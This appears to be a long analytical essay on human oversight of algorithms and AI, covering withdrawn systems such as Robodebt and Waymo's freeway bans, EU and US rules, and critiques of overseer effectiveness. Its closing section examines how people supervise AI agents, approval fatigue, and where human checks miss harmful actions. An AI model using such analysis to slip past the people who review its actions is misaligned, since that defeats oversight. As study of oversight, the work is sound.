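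Oregon's child-welfare agency may have lost a useful tool in this way. It had spent four years piloting software that predicted the risk of child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. A US senator asked about racial bias in the tool, and within two weeks of the story the agency decided to drop it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a similar score reduced injuries to children and seemed to make staff's decisions about Black families fairer. The trial tested a different tool in a different place, so it does not show that Oregon's tool worked. But it does mean that before an agency drops a score for being biased, it needs to know how biased its staff are without it.

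The German state of Baden-Württemberg made a similar decision more carefully. During a trial of PRECOBS, another predictive policing system, it invited an independent review and used the findings in deciding not to adopt the software.

The argument for withdrawal is much stronger where a system makes false accusations on a large scale. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to assess fraud automatically from 2013 to 2015. Australia used a system known as Robodebt from 2016 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. According to Redden and colleagues, both systems relied on error-prone matching of records and wrongly identified thousands of people as overpaid. The consequences included wrongful debt collection, bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown.

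Both governments also left the people they accused to prove that they owed nothing. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, and 400 of them owe nothing. If staff check every case before writing to anyone and catch 300 of the errors, 100 people receive a false demand. If the agency instead writes to all 1,000, and 150 of the 400 manage to clear themselves, the other 250 pay money they do not owe. The same software can therefore be useful for prompting staff to check cases but harmful when it is used to decide them.

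A full comparison would need the error rate of the checks that MiDAS and Robodebt replaced, but a government does not need that figure to stop demanding money from people who owe nothing. Australia's mistake was to abandon Robodebt too late. It kept the system for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

A reversal that follows a change of priorities is harder to assess. Chappidi and Singh's example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that backtracked on its "AI-first" policy in 2025, but they mention it only briefly and give no measure of how well the AI had performed. A company in this position may find that AI answers customers more cheaply than staff do, and later decide that it cares more about difficult complaints, which staff handle better. The AI would then fail the company's new standard despite having met the old one. A reversal on its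 own shows only that managers wanted something different. Similarly, the Chinese lender restored human approval when its interest-rate cap and its market changed.

### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had to take its cars off freeways twice in 2026, even though it has far better performance data than most owners of the systems in these collections.

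Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 reported incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo issued a software recall and kept the cars off freeways until late July, when they gradually started to return, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

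On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

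Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A spokesperson said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo restricted its service rather than abandoning it, since it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

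Waymo's cars have a good overall safety record. The company counted 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

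Neither comparison shows how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. Waymo's figure for human drivers excludes freeways, and the IIHS data predate the company's public freeway trips in California. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from past miles may not describe today's cars.

Even an average that included freeways could hide a dangerous fault. If a fleet had twice the human rate of injury crashes on one mile in every hundred, but an 84% lower rate on the other 99, its overall rate would still be 82% lower, assuming that human drivers crash equally often on all 100. A fleet with an 82% reduction could therefore still have a serious problem with construction zones.

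The DMV had evidence of a fault in a particular class of situations, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a restriction. A milder remedy had also failed, as the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections in the spring. A rule that only kept the cars out of construction zones would have relied on Waymo to know where those zones were, and its ability to do so was in doubt.

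It is unclear whether the restriction made travel safer overall. That depends on how often human drivers make the same mistake and on how passengers travel instead. The published comparisons are not enough to tell whether someone who switches to a human-driven car on the same freeway faces more danger or less.

California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Test drives can provide some of this evidence. But when a specialist brakes before a closure, no one can tell from the drive whether the car would have stopped without help.

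### What happens after a withdrawal

Waymo's return in July was not unusual. Chappidi and Singh excluded many entries from their analysis because the organisation had suspended a system only temporarily or in one place. Uber, for example, stopped its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. The 91 cases that remained are withdrawals that seemed permanent, though some may prove temporary. Many practitioners in the survey expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for instance when staff had more time.

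A product can also return under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". The firm had contracts, many of which had not been disclosed before, with dozens of US cities. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and has kept versions of the predictive software going.

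Suppliers sometimes change how a system works, not just its name. After independent tests exposed weaknesses in the Epic Sepsis Model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. A buyer cannot assume that a revised system either keeps or lacks its predecessor's faults. Redden and colleagues recommend that public bodies planning to adopt a system explain how they have dealt with earlier failures of the same kind. This would be difficult if the supplier's new name hid the connection to those failures.

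Withdrawing a system seldom undoes its past decisions. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the system's owner did not reconsider those decisions. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, as far as the researchers could tell, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Compensation was rare and uneven. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefit fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

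After protests, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned to school-leavers and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. This answered the complaint, but nobody could check which set of grades was more accurate, because the students had not sat the exams.

An organisation may also have no replacement ready. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much care people should receive, officials had to devise a new process quickly, which could involve training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement before they need one. A manager without a replacement has a strong reason to defend a failing system, and may end up with something worse if forced to improvise.

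Withdrawing a system can also remove the evidence needed to judge that decision. Clients who left a quantitative fund could still look up its later returns. But if the invented lender switches off its model, it will have no recommendations to compare with its officers' later decisions. If defaults then rise, its managers will not know whether the model would have avoided them or whether the economy has got worse.

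The lender could continue the comparison by having the model keep scoring applications without showing the scores to its officers, but it would still not learn whether the applicants the officers declined would have repaid. Alternatively, it could first withdraw the model from a random half of its branches and compare the two halves, although it would need enough branches to even out the differences between branches.

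Neither option suits a system that does harm simply by running. A Dutch court stopped a system for detecting benefit fraud because it violated people's right to privacy, and running it in the background would have continued the violation. Where the law allows, an agency in that position can still keep its records of past decisions and use them to find the people whose cases it should reopen.

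## Laws and procedures for human oversight, and tests of whether they work

The law often requires an organisation that keeps an automated system to keep a person in charge of it. Lawmakers have written this requirement in different ways but have seldom asked for evidence that the person improves the results.

### What the rules ask of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the same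 article, overseers should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do, not how well they do it. If the invented lender operated in the EU, its North and South branches could both comply, since officers at both can override the model and could take the same training course. But North's officers correct 70 errors a month and overturn 30 correct decisions, while South's correct 20 and overturn 80. Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives no measure that would distinguish the two branches. The training may help a little, as a warning did for Skitka's students.

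None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and that list includes credit scoring.

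Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

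A lender could try to evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to approve whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It ruled that a bureau's score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A very low override rate might therefore look bad in court, although it may only mean that the score is good.

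US bank regulators used to come closest to asking for measurements of how accurate overrides were. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. The OCC's text advised banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision.

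Only the second sign is reliable, because overrides that keep improving results show that staff know something the model doesn't account for. A high override rate on its own may mean only that staff are making mistakes. A lender that rebuilt its model because of South's overrides would be trying to fix the model when the mistakes were the staff's.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and mentions adjustments to output, but has no passage on analysing overrides. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. The OCC bulletin announcing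 the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, wrote a much stricter text. Staff must document, justify and get approval for each override, and the bank must report overrides to its board. To address agency problems, the text also forbids banks to ignore an approved model's output because it is commercially disappointing.

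### Green's argument against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. They were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about criminal-justice risk scores and Allegheny County's child-protection score. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Others require human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for facial recognition.

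The argument runs as follows.

1. Many government algorithms make serious errors, some of them biased, and apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances differ.
2. Policies permit agencies to use these algorithms on condition that a person oversees the individual decisions.
3. People cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.
4. The condition therefore leaves the harms in place.
5. It also makes the algorithms look safe, so they get less scrutiny than they would without it.
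6. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who had the final say.

Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security. He points out that their drafters had reason to know this, because the policies that cite research on how people use algorithms usually cite it to warn about over-reliance.

The third premise is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. Allegheny's hotline staff and the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial are exceptions. As a default assumption, though, it fits the evidence on most bail judges and on doctors who received wrong advice. A law has to work with ordinary overseers in every agency it covers, so a few good teams are not enough.

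The fifth premise is a claim about politics, and a survey of policy documents cannot establish it. That would take evidence that agencies adopt worse algorithms, or that critics object less, when a person has the final say. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument is a counterexample. Judges would always have made the final decision, yet opponents fought the instrument for years and got its most controversial features removed. The sixth premise has more support, from research on overseers as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when a system fails. But blaming the wrong person is a separate harm from letting errors through, and a law could fix one without fixing the other.

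Green would let governments use algorithms with human overseers, but only under *institutional oversight*. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. It should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates rights, even with an overseer.

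One reply to Green is that a weak safeguard can still be better than none. A clerk who checked each case would have stopped some of the false demands that MiDAS and Robodebt produced. Green could answer that neither government should have adopted such a system, but a rule on human oversight also protects people when an agency wrongly decides that its system is good enough.

Another reply is that the right to contest a decision does not depend on an overseer noticing errors unprompted. Suppose the lender's model declines 400 applicants in a month and is wrong about 60 of them. If half of those 60 complain, and so do a tenth of the other 340, officers receive 64 complaints, 30 of them justified. Nearly half the files they review then contain an error, compared with 15% if they reviewed every decline. The applicant may also bring soft information, such as the severance pay that would have lasted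 the customer until his pension. However, applicants don't complain about loans they should not have been given, and many people with a good case will never write in.

The power to stop a system also has a value that does not show up in override records. California's motor vehicle department noticed a pattern across several incidents involving Waymo cars and restricted the whole fleet, without having to judge any single manoeuvre in real time. This sort of oversight is closer to Green's proposal than to a person checking each output.

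Under institutional oversight, the people who review the justification can also be wrong. For example, Oregon's agency hurriedly dropped its child-welfare tool, and a public vote might have had the same result. An agency may also have no evidence of how well its overseers perform until it has tried the system on real cases. Green's rule would need to allow trials like Grimon and Mills's, or it would block the research it depends on.

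### Procedures that move overseers towards or away from the advice

If oversight works only under some conditions, an organisation can try to create them. Most available procedures make overseers either more or less willing to follow the system, so a procedure that leads them to overrule fewer correct outputs can easily lead them to accept more wrong ones, and vice versa.

| Procedure | Error it should reduce | Error it may increase |
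|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | Overriding right advice |
| Written reasons for overrides | Overriding right advice | Following wrong advice |
| Limits on adjustment | Overriding right advice | Following wrong advice |
| Explanations | Both | Following wrong advice |
| Planted test errors | Following wrong advice | Overriding right advice |
| Outcome feedback | Both | Either, if overseers see only some outcomes |
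| Sending only uncertain cases to people | Both, in those cases | Missing errors in the other cases |
| Stopping rules agreed in advance | Keeping a failed system | Stopping a working one |

Recording an answer before seeing the system's answer is a remedy for anchoring. It made the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment more independent of the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes, and that kind of independence adds errors when the system is usually right. If it led the lender's officers to override 40 more applications at random, and the model is right 85% of the time, they would correct about 6 decisions and make about 34 wrong. Recording an answer first also takes as long as doing the job without the system. But it gives the lender a record of both answers, which shows how often officers gave up a correct decision after seeing the system's advice, something an ordinary override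 log cannot show.

Asking for written reasons should discourage careless overrides. At the Chinese lender, officers added more profit on loans where they had written long notes, but that does not show that writing helped, because officers with something useful to say would write more anyway. The requirement also makes disagreeing harder, much like the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model, and it burdens good overseers as much as bad ones. Suppose the extra paperwork stops 30 randomly chosen overrides at each of the lender's branches. South gains 18 correct decisions and North loses 12. Requiring a supervisor's approval carries a similar risk. The lender could even out the burden between overriding and accepting by also asking officers for a sentence of explanation on a random sample of the recommendations they accept.

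The reasons are probably more useful afterwards, when someone sorts the overrides by reason and checks how many were right. If 36 of the 40 overrides that mention severance pay were right, the lender should add severance pay to the model. If only 18 of the 60 that mention the applicant's attitude were right, it should tell officers to stop relying on attitude. The lender could not learn either fact from the overall accuracy of 54%.

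Limits on adjustment helped the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments but would have hindered the demand planners Fildes and colleagues studied. Before setting a limit, a company therefore needs to know whether its biggest overrides have been its worst or its best, which it can find out from past records.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce both errors by giving the overseer something to judge besides the answer. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, but in Wang and colleagues' lending experiment, they helped people choose when to disagree. An explanation seems to help when the overseer can check it against something, such as the file or the recommendation itself, and may otherwise just persuade the overseer to accept the answer.

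### Testing overseers and telling them the results

Airports use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, to keep screeners alert and to measure how many weapons they catch. The software is useful because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A lender could likewise add wrong recommendations to its loan officers' queue, using old applications with known outcomes so that no applicant is harmed.

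Planting errors is the most direct way for a manager to measure how many errors overseers catch, and it doesn't require waiting two years for loans to default. A precise estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If an officer catches half of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, but if the officer catches half of only 20, the range is roughly 28% to 72%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because an officer who catches every crude mistake may still miss subtle ones.

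The tests can also make overseers too suspicious. If a model is right 99% of the time, evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to justify an override. If planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 1% to 3%, the required ratio falls to about 32. Officers who adjust to the lower ratio will override real recommendations on evidence that is too weak. Telling them how often the planted errors occur might limit this, but it might also lead them to look for the tests.

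Feedback on outcomes is meant to correct people's false confidence in the system or in themselves, and it may have done so for Zara's franchise managers. But feedback is incomplete when the decision itself prevents some outcomes from being observed. The Chinese lender began to evaluate its officers partly on defaults among the loans they had approved, which encouraged them to approve loans carefully but did not penalise them for rejecting good borrowers.

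A lender can find out whether declined applicants would have repaid by approving a few of them at random, but this is cheap only near the cutoff. If a default costs £5,000 and a good loan earns £1,000, an applicant with a 20% chance of default loses the lender £200 on average, and one with a 60% chance loses it £2,600. A lender that experiments only near its cutoff learns about borderline applicants, who may be the ones its officers argue about most, but it learns little about whether the model is wrong when it predicts default with high probability.

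### Choosing the cases, and choosing when to stop

Sending people only the uncertain cases saves their attention for those where they are most likely to help. German lenders already do this with the yellow light that refers an application to a risk analyst. The successful Swedish MASAI trial used a similar approach, with the AI sending most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

In the newest version of their study of advice (November 2026), McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory of when such a design should work. Their algorithm can recommend either option or stay silent, and they assume that a recommendation never moves people away from the recommended option. They show that if people are more likely to follow advice in the cases they would otherwise get wrong, a designer should train the algorithm on people's mistakes, not just on which applicants turned out well. An organisation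 can collect data on those mistakes before it installs the algorithm, provided it can learn how its unaided decisions turned out.

Under routing, nobody reviews the cases where the system is confident and wrong. Suppose the lender's model is confident about 800 of 1,000 applications and gets 64 of them wrong, and is uncertain about the other 200 and gets 86 wrong. Officers who see only the 200, with time to read them properly, might cut the errors there from 86 to 60. The total would fall from 150 to 124, but more than half of the remaining errors would be in files that no one opens. In a recession, the number of these unseen errors could grow quickly without any drop in the model's confidence. Sending officers a random sample of the confident cases would not catch most of these errors, but it would show that their number was rising.

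Stopping rules agreed in advance should keep managers from panicking after a bad week or endlessly excusing a broken system, but the threshold is hard to choose. For funds like the hypothetical one with a 5% edge, a rule to close after any three-year loss would shut 19% of the good funds and 50% of funds with no edge. Closing only after a loss of 30 points over the same period would shut about one good fund in 200, but would leave open about 96% of the funds with no edge. A fund with daily leverage cannot wait three years, while a lender with thousands of loans can set a much more precise rule.

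Evidence about stopping rules comes from episodes, not trials. One danger is that organisations with similar rules may all stop at once and make things worse for each other, as quantitative funds that hit their lenders' limits probably did in August 2007. A stopping rule also needs conditions for restarting. California stated what Waymo would have to demonstrate before its cars could return to freeways, which gives the company a target and makes it harder for either side to change the standard later.

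### Approving an agent's actions

All of these procedures assume that an overseer judges one output at a time. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and reading the results. It may act hundreds of times between checks. If each action is right 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one mistake. Later steps may build on that mistake, and rejecting the final report does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

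The OCC's framework for bank examiners (2026) covers AI, including agents, under the name "Super Intelligence", a term the US government recently adopted. It offers two forms of oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A *human in the loop* reviews and approves an action before it happens. A *human on the loop* monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC suggests that banks choose according to factors such as how serious and reversible a mistake would be and how many actions the agent takes. It says, for example, that a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The framework sets no requirements for banks.

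Many users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, seem to have moved from approving each step towards watching the agent and interrupting when needed. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News's summary of an Anthropic study from early 2026. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they interrupted when something seemed unusual.

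Less encouraging explanations would produce much the same figures. Users who are asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one, whereas those who have turned off approval requests can only interrupt, so interruptions should rise as more users turn them off, even if nobody becomes more watchful. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the agent will have left. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so part of the change may be users switching to the setting they wanted.

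Comparisons of how often users interrupt a system also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Suppose a new user's turns each contain 10 actions and an experienced user's each contain 50. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once per 200 actions and the experienced user about once per 556. The experienced user would then be interrupting more often per turn but much less often per action.

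Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Something similar happens with drug alerts in hospitals, though the habit there is to dismiss the message rather than click "approve".

An approval rate, like an override rate, does not show whether people are catching errors. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 10 of the requests are for harmful actions. A user who approves 970 requests may have refused all 10 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones, or may have refused 30 harmless ones and approved all 10 harmful ones.

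Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which software handles most of these permission decisions, the default on several of its plans. The company found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If users are approving requests out of habit, little oversight would be lost by replacing their clicks. However, the company compared auto mode with manual review as people currently do it, and a user who faced five questions a day instead of several hundred might review them much better. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but this is a gain in output rather than oversight, and the teams that adopted it first may already have been more productive.

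Anthropic concluded in its study of autonomy that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. That may be true of the agents' ability to finish tasks, but an agent that can do five hours' work may still need someone to stop it from deleting the wrong folder. A company could test whether its programmers would step in by planting a few destructive commands among the agent's requests, in a disposable copy of a project, and counting how many the programmers approve.
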